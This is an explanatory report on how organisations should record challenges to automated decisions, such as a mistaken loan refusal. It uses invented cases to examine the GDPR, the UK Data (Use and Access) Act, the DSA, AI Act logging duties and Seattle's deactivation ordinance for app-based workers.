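# Records of Challenges to AI Decisions and How Regulators Check That Appeals Are Fair

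## Challenging an AI decision and why the records matter

A challenge to an AI decision is a request by an affected person that an organisation reconsider a decision made wholly or partly by an automated system. Statutes also call it an appeal, a complaint or a contestation. The decision might be a bank refusing a loan, an employer rejecting an applicant, a welfare agency claiming back payments or a social media company closing an account. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people have legal rights to challenge many of these decisions, and the organisation that made the decision usually hears the challenge first. Because the organisation is checking its own work, a regulator who wants to know whether it does so fairly depends heavily on the records it keeps.

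### One refused loan

In an invented case, Irena Kos, a self-employed joiner in the EU, asks her bank on 2 March for €8,000 to replace her van. A scoring system combines her application with her account history and her file at a credit reference agency. It gives her 566 points, below the 600 the bank requires, and refuses her within seconds, without any employee looking at the application. The bank is the decision-maker, meaning the organisation that made the original decision, even though the refusal was automated.

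That evening the bank sends Kos a notice with a reason (an unpaid debt of €1,140 on her credit file) and a link customers can use to ask it to reconsider.

The debt belongs to another woman with the same name, who is a customer of a telephone company that Kos has never used. Kos gets a letter from the company confirming this, and on 9 March she uploads it through the link with a short explanation. She has now made a challenge. The term "challenger" covers both her and anyone acting for her, such as a debt adviser.

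The next step is internal review, in which the decision-maker reconsiders its own decision. On 30 March an employee runs the application through the scoring system again, gets 566 again, and writes to Kos that the refusal was in line with the bank's lending criteria. The reply is accurate but useless, because the second run used the same incorrect debt figure.

Kos goes to the banking ombudsman for external review, which means reconsideration by a body independent of the decision-maker. The ombudsman asks for the bank's file and finds the letter in it, but no sign that the reviewer opened it. On 2 June the ombudsman tells the bank to decide again without the debt, and the new score is 641. The last stage is correction, in which the bank pays out the loan, fixes its own records and asks the credit reference agency to fix the file. Correction is a separate stage because an organisation can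 concede the point and still not act on it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a study of legal disputes over algorithms, gives the example of a credit bureau that acknowledges an error but does not update the record.

Little of this is specific to banks or to AI. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found much the same sequence, borrowed from how complaints departments, ombudsmen and tribunals already handle human decisions. None of the submissions described in detail how a person would lodge a challenge, and they did not agree on what a review should involve.

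### The rights to challenge

Kos's main right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. The article restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions where, for example, the person has consented or a contract requires it. Article 22(3) then entitles her at least to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues note that guidance on the article points to an internal review without specifying how to carry it out.

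People can make little use of a right to contest a decision if they cannot tell what went wrong. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over the algorithm is not. If the organisation claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much of it she may see.

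A "different data, different result" explanation works well for Kos because the problem is a wrong entry, and the bank need only tell her that she would have passed without the debt. It works less well for other people. Computer scientists use the word "recourse" for changes a person can make to flip a decision. Lyons and colleagues explain that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the decision was correct. Advice to move house doesn't help an applicant who objects to a bank scoring her by postcode.

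The GDPR's wording is under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on simplifying data protection rules on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the package would amend the GDPR and next goes to three-way talks with the European Parliament and the Commission.

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards, and adds that it does not apply retroactively. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. For any significant decision made without meaningful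 human involvement, the safeguards now require an organisation to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Under the draft, an organisation must act on a challenge within one month, or three if the request is complex. The reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should consider any new evidence the person sends. If Kos had lived in the UK, her bank's three-week review would have met the deadline but not the expectation that the reviewer consider new evidence.

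The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people who lose a post or an account to a platform's moderation challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms to run an internal complaint system and to handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must promptly reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must always give the user a reasoned answer. It may not produce that answer by software alone; qualified staff must supervise it. In the same text, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any certified out-of-court settlement body for external review, although the body's decision does not bind the platform.

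Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives the least of the four. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the "high-risk" systems that the Act lists, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person harmed by such a decision can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but nobody has to reconsider the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR does, as it would for Kos. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that regulators treat the explanation as the first of two steps, with a complaint to a market surveillance authority as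 the second.

It is unclear how useful Article 86 is yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Duties the amendment did not address keep their original dates, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026). Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define the systems it covers do not apply yet.

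### Why the system's own log is not enough

The bank's scoring system kept a system log, which is the record an AI system automatically generates about its own operation. In Kos's case, the log has two entries, dated 2 March and 30 March, each with the model version, inputs, score and cut-off. Both entries are accurate, but someone who had only the log would conclude that the system had worked properly twice and would not know that a letter had arrived between those dates.

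*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) argues that a challenge is about whether a particular decision followed the rules that applied to it. A reviewer can check this only if someone recorded the inputs, the relevant state of the world and the version of the system in use at the time. The paper's example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by as much as 30% after a rival, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared Lufthansa after the airline showed that the cheaper seats had sold out and that its price bands were comparable to those of earlier years. This would be hard to show without dated records of sales and prices.

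But this kind of trail ends at the decision. Whether the bank heard Kos fairly depends on what its staff did afterwards, without the scoring system. The ICO therefore asks for both an audit trail of the key points in the automated decision and a record of how a person reviewed it.

The fuller record is a challenge log, which records in time order everything that happens to a challenge, from the notice of the decision until the outcome is carried out. It has to start with the notice, before any challenge exists, because much goes wrong before a reviewer is involved. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had trouble doing so. Users reported that they could find no instructions for appealing or that the platform never replied.

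Such a log is useful first to Kos herself, because it proves that the bank had her letter. Without it, the ombudsman has only her word against the bank's. Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithmic decisions and sorted them by whether the people affected had obtained evidence about the system. Among the resolved cases, people with at least some access succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. This gap is unreliable because eleven cases are few, a single researcher did all the coding, and borderline cases went into the "none" group when the claim stayed vague, which will have put some weak claims there. Stewart says that selection effects are almost certainly behind the association. A modest reading is that people with no evidence about the system rarely win the disputes that get this far.

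The log is also useful to the decision-maker. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), writing mainly about government decisions, point out that challenges can reveal systemic errors. If twenty customers a month show that a debt on their credit file belongs to someone with the same name, the bank's way of matching people to files is broken. The bank will learn this sooner from the challenges than from its scoring system, which is working as designed. The ICO likewise advises organisations to monitor the results of human reviews, since frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system.

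Records also matter to regulators, who can compare challenges from thousands of people and across organisations. Australia's "robo-debt" scheme shows the danger of treating each challenge separately. For four years the government used an automated system to match welfare payments against tax returns and raise debts, and it sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing. Lyons and colleagues recount that a tribunal overturned some of these debts for reasons that applied well beyond the individual case, but that the system kept running. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Records alone would not have stopped the scheme, because the government already had the tribunal's rulings, but an outside body with the power to collect those rulings and act on them might have.

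### What counts as a fair procedure

Psychologists have studied for decades what makes people regard a procedure as fair. The best-known work is Tom Tyler's. His *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) drew on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts. Tyler found that people's view of an authority depended less on whether they had won than on whether they could put their side and whether the authority seemed neutral, respectful and sincere about getting things right. Even a mistaken refusal would have been easier for Kos to accept if it had dealt with her letter instead of giving her a sentence about lending criteria. But Tyler studied perceptions of fairness, and a courteous procedure can leave people content with wrong decisions.

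Legal scholars approach the question through due process, the principle that an authority must give people a fair hearing before or after it acts against them. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States, where most proposals have favoured system-wide regulation. They classify such rights by whether they consist of rules, which fix the steps in advance, or standards, which leave room for judgement. They also classify them by whether they concentrate on procedure or give the challenger substantive rights, which affect the result.

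By that scheme the GDPR's right is a procedural standard, since it requires some way to contest and leaves the rest open. The UK's is similar, but ministers may make regulations on how and when organisations must provide the safeguards, which would make it more like a rule. Article 20 of the DSA adds some substance, because a platform must reverse its decision when the complaint gives sufficient grounds. The type of requirement affects which records a regulator needs. Two dates are enough to check a one-month deadline, but to check whether a review was "diligent", the regulator needs to know what the reviewer looked at.

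There is also no settled view of what challenges are for. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues read came mostly from academics and companies, so they don't represent the full range of people affected. They described the ability to contest a decision sometimes as a good in itself and sometimes as a means to accountability or fairness, but consistently as a protection for individuals. Lyons and colleagues are wary of relying on that protection, because it works only when the injured person takes action and so helps busy and badly informed people least. They would keep it as a last line of defence behind careful design and independent oversight. If challenges are meant to protect people, a procedure should be judged by the errors it corrects, but if the purpose is to give people a say in decisions about their lives, a hearing has value even to someone who rightly loses.

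A workable definition has to serve both views. A challenge procedure is fair when it meets four conditions:

1. People can find it and use it. The notice reaches them and explains how to challenge, and neither cost nor complexity puts them off.
2. They can present evidence, including evidence on matters the system never considered. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes this point about public benefits: if the legal test is "medical necessity", an applicant must be able to meet it with facts that the software did not take into account.
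3. They get an impartial and timely review, with reasons. In an internal review the reviewer works for the decision-maker, so impartiality there means having no stake in the first decision and real authority to change it.
4. The decision-maker carries out the outcome.

Kos's bank did well on the first condition, since her notice arrived the same day and the link worked. It half met the second, because it accepted her letter but then ignored it. The review was quick, but its reasons did not address her argument, and nothing in the file shows whether the reviewer could have overruled the score. The bank acted on the outcome three months after the refusal, on the ombudsman's instruction.

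## What a record of a challenge should contain

The ombudsman would have learned more from the file on Irena Kos if the bank had decided in advance what its staff and software should record at each stage of a challenge. Researchers have developed principles for such a record, and Seattle has put a detailed version into law for delivery workers who are locked out of their apps.

### Why the record needs context

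*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes its principles from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. A court asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts and avoided even the appearance of bias, but rarely whether the decision was right. A judge can do this without access to the official's mind. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can likewise assess much of an automated decision without understanding how the model works internally, by checking what data went in, who selected it and what people did with the result.

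"Reviewable Automated Decision-Making" calls a process "reviewable" when the organisation keeps the technical and organisational records needed to assess it. The records cover four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating it afterwards. A challenge log belongs mainly to the last two stages, though challenges can lead back to the earlier ones. Repeated matching errors in a bank's system, for example, raise the question of what the bank tested before using it.

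Cobbe and colleagues note that problems often begin outside the model, as they did for Kos, and that even a perfect explanation of the model would not reveal them. They call it "unwitting opacity" when no record exists because nobody thought the organisational side worth recording. They also warn that an incomplete record can mislead people about where the fault lies, as the bank's system log would have done.

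Their most useful advice for challenges is to record what actually happens, since daily practice tends to differ from the manual. If the bank's manual tells reviewers to consider all new evidence, the manual alone doesn't show whether anyone considered Kos's letter. They also advise against recording everything. A log of every keystroke takes up storage, exposes personal data to leaks and surveillance, and can make the one entry that matters hard to find. Each item should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and understandable to the people who will use it.

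Cobbe and colleagues leave each organisation to choose its fields by working out who might call it to account and for what. That makes sense for an engineer designing one system, but a regulator who wants to compare forty banks needs a common list, because otherwise each bank may keep something different.

### A complete record

The table below is one such list, filled in for Kos as a complete log would have recorded her case.

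| Stage | Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Reference, date and result | Which decision is at issue? | L-20418, 2 March, loan of €8,000 refused |
| Decision | Model version and rules in force | What produced the result? | Scoring model 4.2; lending criteria of 12 January; cut-off 600 |
| Decision | Inputs and their sources | What did the system rely on? | Application; account history; credit file as of 2 March, with an unpaid debt of €1,140 |
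| Decision | Output and human involvement | Did a person take part? | Score 566; no employee involved |
| Notice | Time, channel and content | Did the bank tell her, and how? | 2 March, 19:30, customer account; reason and challenge link included |
| Notice | First opening | Did the notice reach her? | 2 March, 20:14 |
| Challenge | Start, and last step reached | Could she use the procedure? | Started 9 March, 18:02; submitted 18:20 |
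| Challenge | Grounds | What does she think is wrong? | The debt belongs to another woman with the same name |
| Challenge | Evidence, with time of receipt | What did she send? | Letter from the telephone company, 9 March, 18:17 |
| Internal review | Reviewer's identity and role | Who decided, and had they a stake in the first decision? | Employee 3317, customer support; no earlier part in the case |
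| Internal review | Reviewer's authority | Could the reviewer change the result? | May re-run a score; may not override it |
| Internal review | Material consulted | What did the reviewer look at? | Application and new score; letter not opened |
| Internal review | Outcome, date and reply to each ground | What did the reviewer decide, and why? | 30 March, refusal upheld as in line with lending criteria; no reply on the debt |
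| External review | Onward appeal | Did she take it further? | Banking ombudsman, 14 April |
| External review | Outcome and date | Did an outsider agree with the bank? | 2 June, bank to decide again without the debt |
| Correction | New decision | What changed for her? | 3 June, score 641, loan approved |
| Correction | Date of each remedy | Did the bank carry the outcome out? | Loan paid and bank's records changed 5 June; credit file corrected 19 June |
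| Correction | Cause of the error | Could it happen to others? | Debt matched to the wrong person by name |

The bank has to store a copy of the credit file as it stood on 2 March. A link to the live file is not enough, because the debt disappears from it on 19 June and the refusal then looks inexplicable. If the model goes on learning after the decision, the bank also has to store the version that made it. Aler Tubella and colleagues add that an organisation should write its rules down in advance as a formal specification, so that a reviewer or a program can check a contested decision against it. In their airline example, prices "comparable to previous years" means that the price range of a booking band may not differ by more than 30% from that band's five-year average for the same route and day. A bank's rule might be that a debt counts against an applicant only if name, date of birth and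 address all match.

Full records are sometimes impossible for technical or privacy reasons. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that an organisation can then re-run the decision while a monitoring program checks for broken rules. This catches only violations of rules that someone has already written down. The bank's re-run of Kos's application failed because there was no rule about matching.

The record needs separate entries for when the notice was sent and when the customer opened it, because the time limit for a challenge starts even if the message goes to a spam folder and nobody sees it. It is hard to tell whether a customer has opened an email, since some mail programs load messages before anyone reads them. A login to the customer's account is better evidence.

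The log should start a new entry when someone opens the challenge form, and keep the last step they reached if they give up. Suppose 300 customers open the form in a month and 210 of them leave at a page that requires a certified copy of an identity document. A complaints report would show 90 challenges and no obvious problem, while the log would show where the other 210 customers stopped. The bank needs only the last step, and storing the half-written text of people who decided not to send it would be disproportionate.

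A staff number is enough to identify the reviewer. An auditor can use it to check that the reviewer did not make the first decision and to spot an employee who rejects every challenge. The entry for authority has to be specific. "Complaints handler" is too vague, but "may re-run a score; may not override it" explains why Kos had no chance on 30 March. Software can list the documents a reviewer opens, but the list doesn't show whether the reviewer considered them.

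The log should pair each of the challenger's grounds with the reply to it. The space beside Kos's only ground would then be blank, because the bank didn't answer it. If the log has only one free-text box for reasons, the bank can fill it with its sentence about lending criteria, and the record will look complete. The outcome should be recorded in fixed categories that describe what changed for the challenger. If a bank grants the loan "as a gesture of goodwill" and files the case as withdrawn, its figures leave out a reversal.

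The record should also give the date of the outcome and the date of correction separately. Kos won on 2 June and received her money on 5 June, but her credit file stayed wrong for another two weeks, during which any other lender would have refused her for the same reason. The ombudsman's decision should be in the same record, under the same reference, so that people can find cases in which the bank upheld its own decision and the ombudsman then disagreed.

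### Decisions nobody challenged

A regulator cannot tell from the challenges alone what share of refusals were challenged. Suppose two banks each report 50 challenges and 25 reversals in a year, but one refused 500 loans and the other 50,000. Customers challenged a tenth of the refusals at the first bank and one in a thousand at the second. The second bank's customers may have had little to complain about, or they may not have found the link for challenging a refusal.

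The log has to include every adverse decision so that the regulator can calculate a challenge rate and compare the people who challenged with those who did not. An unchallenged refusal needs only the entries for the decision and the notice, plus the date on which the time for a challenge ran out. This takes little extra work, since most of it is already in the system log. The notice entries are worth keeping because a customer who never received the refusal did not choose to accept it.

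### Seattle's rules for locked-out delivery workers

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, *Ordinance 126878* (Seattle City Council, 2023), took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies to companies that arrange work through an app for at least 250 people worldwide, such as Uber's delivery business and the grocery service Instacart. "Deactivation" means blocking a worker's access to the app or materially restricting it. Suspensions of less than 48 hours for reasons unrelated to the worker, such as a network outage, do not count. The ordinance does not cover ride-hail drivers. New York City has a separate law, Local Law 52 of 2026, for drivers of its large ride-hail services. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2026) has proposed rules to implement it.

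The Council acted partly because background checks were mixing up people's identities, which was Kos's problem. It also found that many companies had no process for a person to reconsider a deactivation case by case, and little incentive to create one.

A company must normally give the worker 14 days' notice before deactivation. The notice must identify the policy and the incident, include the records the company relied on and explain how to challenge the decision. If the worker has committed "egregious misconduct", such as assault or theft, the company may deactivate them at once, but the notice must arrive by the time the deactivation takes effect.

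The worker then has 90 days to make a challenge, and the company has 14 days to answer it. The answer must contain a written statement certified by someone at the company with authority to reinstate the worker. That person can do one of three things:

- substantiate the deactivation with evidence and respond in substance to the worker's questions and claims;
- explain what extraordinary circumstances require a delay, and give an expected date;
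- accept that the worker did not break the policy, and reinstate them.

Under such a rule, the bank could not have answered Kos with a sentence about lending criteria. The certificate also records the authority of at least one person, though a manager can sign an answer without studying the case. If no answer arrives within the 14 days, the worker can complain to the city or go to court.

Workers get much of the record. With the deactivation notice, the company must give the worker the date, time and place of each incident, a copy of the evidence it considered and a certified statement that the records are true and accurate. It must pass on any further evidence within 14 days of receiving it. The company may conceal a customer's identity if it reasonably fears for that person's safety. When a complaint from a customer or another third party is the sole basis for the deactivation, the company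 may provide only a summary of the records. Workers may therefore see the least evidence when the decision rests on one person's word, which is when they most need to test it.

The company must also keep a compliance file for every deactivation, whether or not the worker challenges it. According to the ordinance, the file may include:

- the deactivation notice;
- the date on which the company finished its investigation;
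- whether the case involved egregious misconduct, and of what kind;
- whether there were extraordinary circumstances, and which;
- the number of jobs the worker completed in the 180 days before the notice;
- how many of those jobs involved work in Seattle;
- the date of any challenge;
- all the company's responses to the worker about the challenge;
- any other records required by the director of the city's Office of Labor Standards.

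The two job counts are there because the ordinance protects only workers who did at least a quarter of their recent jobs in Seattle, or whose deactivation arose from an incident while they were working there. The wording "may include" lets the director set the contents by rule.

Compared with the record for Kos, the list covers dates well but includes little about the review itself. It omits the material the reviewer consulted, the version of any algorithm involved, any challenge the worker started and abandoned, and the date of reinstatement. Other provisions fill some of these gaps. The company must keep the evidence for the deactivation and all records of the challenge, including whatever the worker sent. It also needs to know when it reinstated people to complete its returns to the city.

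The retention period is three years, which is also the city's deadline for opening an investigation. This leaves too little margin, because a worker who complains in the last week of the third year may find that the company has just lawfully deleted the earliest records.

### What happens when records are missing

Missing records usually help the organisation that lost them, because the challenger cannot prove what was in them, but in Seattle they count against the company. If a company fails to keep adequate compliance records, the law presumes that it violated the ordinance for each worker whose records are missing, for the period concerned. The same presumption applies if the company has the records but does not disclose them properly to the worker. The company can rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, which it will rarely have without records. That standard is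 higher than the "more likely than not" test that the city must otherwise meet at a hearing.

Two further provisions make the presumption harder to avoid. The Office of Labor Standards can ask the city's hearing examiner to subpoena the records, and a company that fails to comply before the office issues its order may not use those records later to appeal the findings. If nobody can work out what the worker would have earned because the company did not produce records, the office may award lost pay of at least eight hours a day at the city's minimum wage for large employers. In addition to lost pay and interest, the office may order damages of up to twice the lost pay. The ordinance as passed capped the civil penalty for a first violation at $622.85 per worker, with yearly increases for inflation. That penalty is trivial for a large company in a single case but becomes substantial if the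 company failed to keep files on thousands of workers.

### The returns to the city

The ordinance also requires companies to send returns to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards at least quarterly until 1 July 2026 and at least every six months after that. However, the office's *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* (2025) schedules quarterly returns through the end of 2027. The first return was due by 31 July 2025 and had to cover the period from 1 January.

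The core of each return is a table with one row per week. Each row gives the number of deactivations, reinstatements and challenges, and the number of challenges for which the company delayed its answer because of extraordinary circumstances. It also gives the number of deactivations whose 90-day challenge period ended that week without a challenge. A worker deactivated in January may not be counted in that column until April, so the figures in one row cover different people. The reinstatements include workers whom the company let back in without a challenge, so dividing them by the number of challenges would overstate how often challenges succeed.

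Other tables cover the number of legal actions and the company's deactivation policies, with the dates of any changes. Tables also show how long workers had been on the app before the company deactivated them and how long challenges lasted, with separate figures for challenges that ended in reinstatement and those in which the company upheld its decision. The company also reports how long deactivations lasted by type of case, such as background checks, missing documents or cases in which customer ratings played a part.

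For each of these durations, the city wants the count, the total, the mean and five percentiles. The 75th percentile, for example, is the length that three quarters of cases do not exceed. The guide gives an example of ten deactivations that lasted 4, 4, 5, 6, 9, 15, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days. The mean is 13.3 days, and the median, which is the 50th percentile, is 12. If these were the days a company took to answer ten challenges, both averages would fall within the 14-day limit even though five answers were late. The 75th percentile, 18.75 days, is over the limit. The city could tell from these figures only that between a quarter and a half of the answers were late, because the returns have no field for ordinary lateness. A count of answers sent after day 14 would be more useful than all five percentiles.

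The recorded lengths of deactivations can also mislead. If a deactivation is still in force when the quarter ends, the company counts the days only up to that date. If it permanently removes a worker three days before the quarter ends, it therefore records a length of three days, the same as for a worker who returned after three days. Small errors in the instructions can distort the records too. The guide's calendar gives 28 August as the start of the last quarter of 2026, a month before the previous quarter ends, but its week numbers indicate 28 September. A company that followed the calendar literally would count a month of deactivations twice.

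The returns contain no names. They break down the workforce by preferred language and neighbourhood, but they do not break down the workers who were deactivated or who made a challenge. The city therefore cannot tell from the regular returns whether Spanish speakers challenge less often than English speakers, even though a company must offer the challenge procedure in the worker's main language if the company knows it.

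The city's office may also demand a sample of more precise data, including disaggregated records, which are individual entries instead of totals. It decides what the sample covers and in what format the company must send it. The stated purpose is to check the quality and accuracy of the totals. A company that knows the city can ask for the underlying entries also has a reason to get its totals right.

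It is unclear whether the city has published any totals from the returns. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026), a press release of 6 March, gives figures only from the office's own casework. Since January 2025, 249 workers had asked the office about the law. It had helped more than 30 of them get reactivated, and in more than 20 instances it had made companies redo the deactivation process correctly. Without the number of deactivations in the city, nobody can tell whether 30 is a lot. The Council asked for a report by 1 September 2026 on how the ordinance was working, which would be the obvious place to publish the totals.

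### What the city cannot yet enforce

Until 1 June 2027 the Seattle Office of Labor Standards can enforce only part of the ordinance. According to the office's *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, it can check that the company gave notice, handed over its records, ran a challenge procedure and answered within 14 days, and it can act against retaliation. These duties are mostly procedural, but the office may also object to a written policy that has no reasonable relation to the company's operations.

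The Seattle Office of Labor Standards may not yet decide whether a company investigated fairly, had enough evidence, applied its policy consistently or imposed a proportionate penalty. According to its *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* page, the office cannot investigate whether a company acted "for a permissible reason". If Kos had delivered groceries in Seattle, the office could have penalised the company for an answer that ignored her letter, but it could not have ruled that the company had confused her with someone else. She could have sued on that ground herself, because the delay applies only to the office.

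In the meantime, procedural powers can make a company repeat its process and look at a case again, as happened more than 20 times. Some workers may get their accounts back as a result, but the press release does not give the outcomes.

### The challenge in court

Uber and Instacart sued in 2024 to block the ordinance. They challenged its requirements that a company give workers a written deactivation policy and that the policy be reasonably related to "safe and efficient operations". The companies argued that these requirements violated the First Amendment by forcing them to speak, and that the wording was too vague to follow. A district court refused to suspend the law while the case went on.

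On 4 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld that refusal in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*. The majority held that the ordinance regulates conduct, the deactivation of workers, and affects speech only incidentally. It added that even if the policy were speech, it would be commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly, and the provisions would still pass that weaker test. All three judges agreed that the wording was clear enough.

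Judge Bennett dissented on the speech question, partly because of the enforcement dates. Until June 2027 the office can fine a company over its written policy but not over an unwarranted deactivation, so Bennett considered the duty to write the policy more than a by-product of regulating conduct. The majority replied that workers can already sue over any violation, and that the office can already enforce the challenge procedure and workers' access to records.

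The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and was not a final judgment, so it settles less than the city's announcement of a "major victory" suggests. The opinion also mentions a stay that the parties had agreed to and that was still in place at the time, but does not explain which parts of the ordinance it covered. Uber and Instacart then asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026) reported on 8 June in *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* that the city had opposed the request.

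The companies did not contest the compliance files or the returns in this appeal, but part of the majority's reasoning could support a future challenge to the returns. The Ninth Circuit had earlier ruled against two state laws that made social media companies report to the government on harmful content. The majority said Seattle's ordinance was different because it covers only communications between a company and its workers and does not direct the company to produce a report. That is true of the two provisions before the court, but other parts of the ordinance do require reports to the city. The city would have a good answer to such a challenge, because the social media laws made companies give their opinions on controversial subjects, while Seattle's returns consist almost entirely of counts, dates and durations.

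## What AI, data protection and platform-work law requires

Seattle's ordinance lists the records a company must keep about each case. Laws that apply more widely rarely do. Some require a log of how the AI system operates, but only up to the decision. Others give people a right to a review, but the organisation has to work out what evidence of the review it needs.

### The AI Act's logs and documents

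The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on technical records. They apply to high-risk systems, including credit scoring. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Kos's bank is a deployer, and would also be the provider if it had built the scoring system itself.

Article 12 of the AI Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article does not mention people who contest a decision. An engineer could arguably comply by logging error rates and version changes, without storing the individual inputs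 that a challenger would need.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. People verify the match before anyone acts on it, so even these required entries include nothing about a later challenge.

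Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, so an employer that rents a recruitment tool may have none if they are on the vendor's servers. Other EU or national law can change the period, and the Act mentions data protection law in particular. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so Kos's bank would look to that law for its retention period.

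Article 18 requires the provider to keep its documents about the system for much longer, until ten years after the system went on the market. These include the technical documentation, the quality management papers and the declaration that the system complies with the Act. In an old case, they could show how the scoring model was supposed to treat an unpaid debt, but they contain nothing about Kos.

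Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe what they will do if a risk materialises, including their "arrangements for internal governance and complaint mechanisms". They must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator therefore receives a description of the complaint procedure, but no figures on how many people used it or succeeded.

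A challenge can also enter the Act's records through incident reporting. The Act defines a "serious incident" to include an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. If a rejected job applicant's challenge revealed unlawful discrimination, the employer would probably have to report it. It is less clear whether one debt matched to the wrong person would count as a serious incident.

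The postponement to 2 December 2027 covers most of these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to its recitals. Systems already on the market by the new date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that bought a recruitment tool in 2026 could therefore use it for years without any duty under the AI Act to log its decisions.

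### When the log expires before the case does

Only three and a half months passed between the refusal and the correction of Kos's credit file, so a log kept for six months would still have existed when the file was corrected. Many people find out later than she did that something went wrong, or wait longer for an answer.

In another invented case, set in January 2028, a hotel group's recruitment system rejects Marek Dolan's application to be a night manager. The system is new enough to come under the Act, and the group deletes the system's logs after six months. In late May, a friend who works there tells Dolan that the system fails to recognise some foreign diplomas, including his.

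| Date | Event | System log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The system rejects the application | Created |
| 2 June (month five) | Dolan makes a challenge | Still available |
| 10 July | Six months have passed | Deleted automatically |
| 28 July | After extending its deadline, the group upholds the rejection | Gone |
| 5 September | Dolan complains to the data protection authority | Gone |
| 20 October (month ten) | The authority opens the case and asks what the system read from his diploma | Gone |

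Dolan was not late, because the GDPR sets no deadline for contesting an automated decision. The group kept its log for six months, the minimum period. The authority could argue that this was too short to be "appropriate" for a system whose decisions people can still contest after that, and it might penalise the group on that ground, but a penalty would not restore the data.

A retention hold prevents the loss by suspending the deletion of particular records until someone lifts it. When Dolan submits his challenge on 2 June, the group's software looks up the reference number of the original decision and marks everything stored under it, including the log entry, the inputs, the model version and the rejection notice. On 10 July the deletion program removes the entries for the other applicants of 10 January but skips Dolan's. The group lifts the hold once the external review is over, the time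 for any further appeal has passed and the group has put the outcome into effect.

The hold should start automatically when the challenge arrives. If an employee first has to decide whether the challenge has merit, the log may be deleted while the challenge awaits review. The hold also has to cover records that other companies keep. If a vendor runs the recruitment system, the hotel group needs a contract that requires the vendor to suspend deletion as soon as the group tells it to. The challenge log should show who set the hold and who lifted it.

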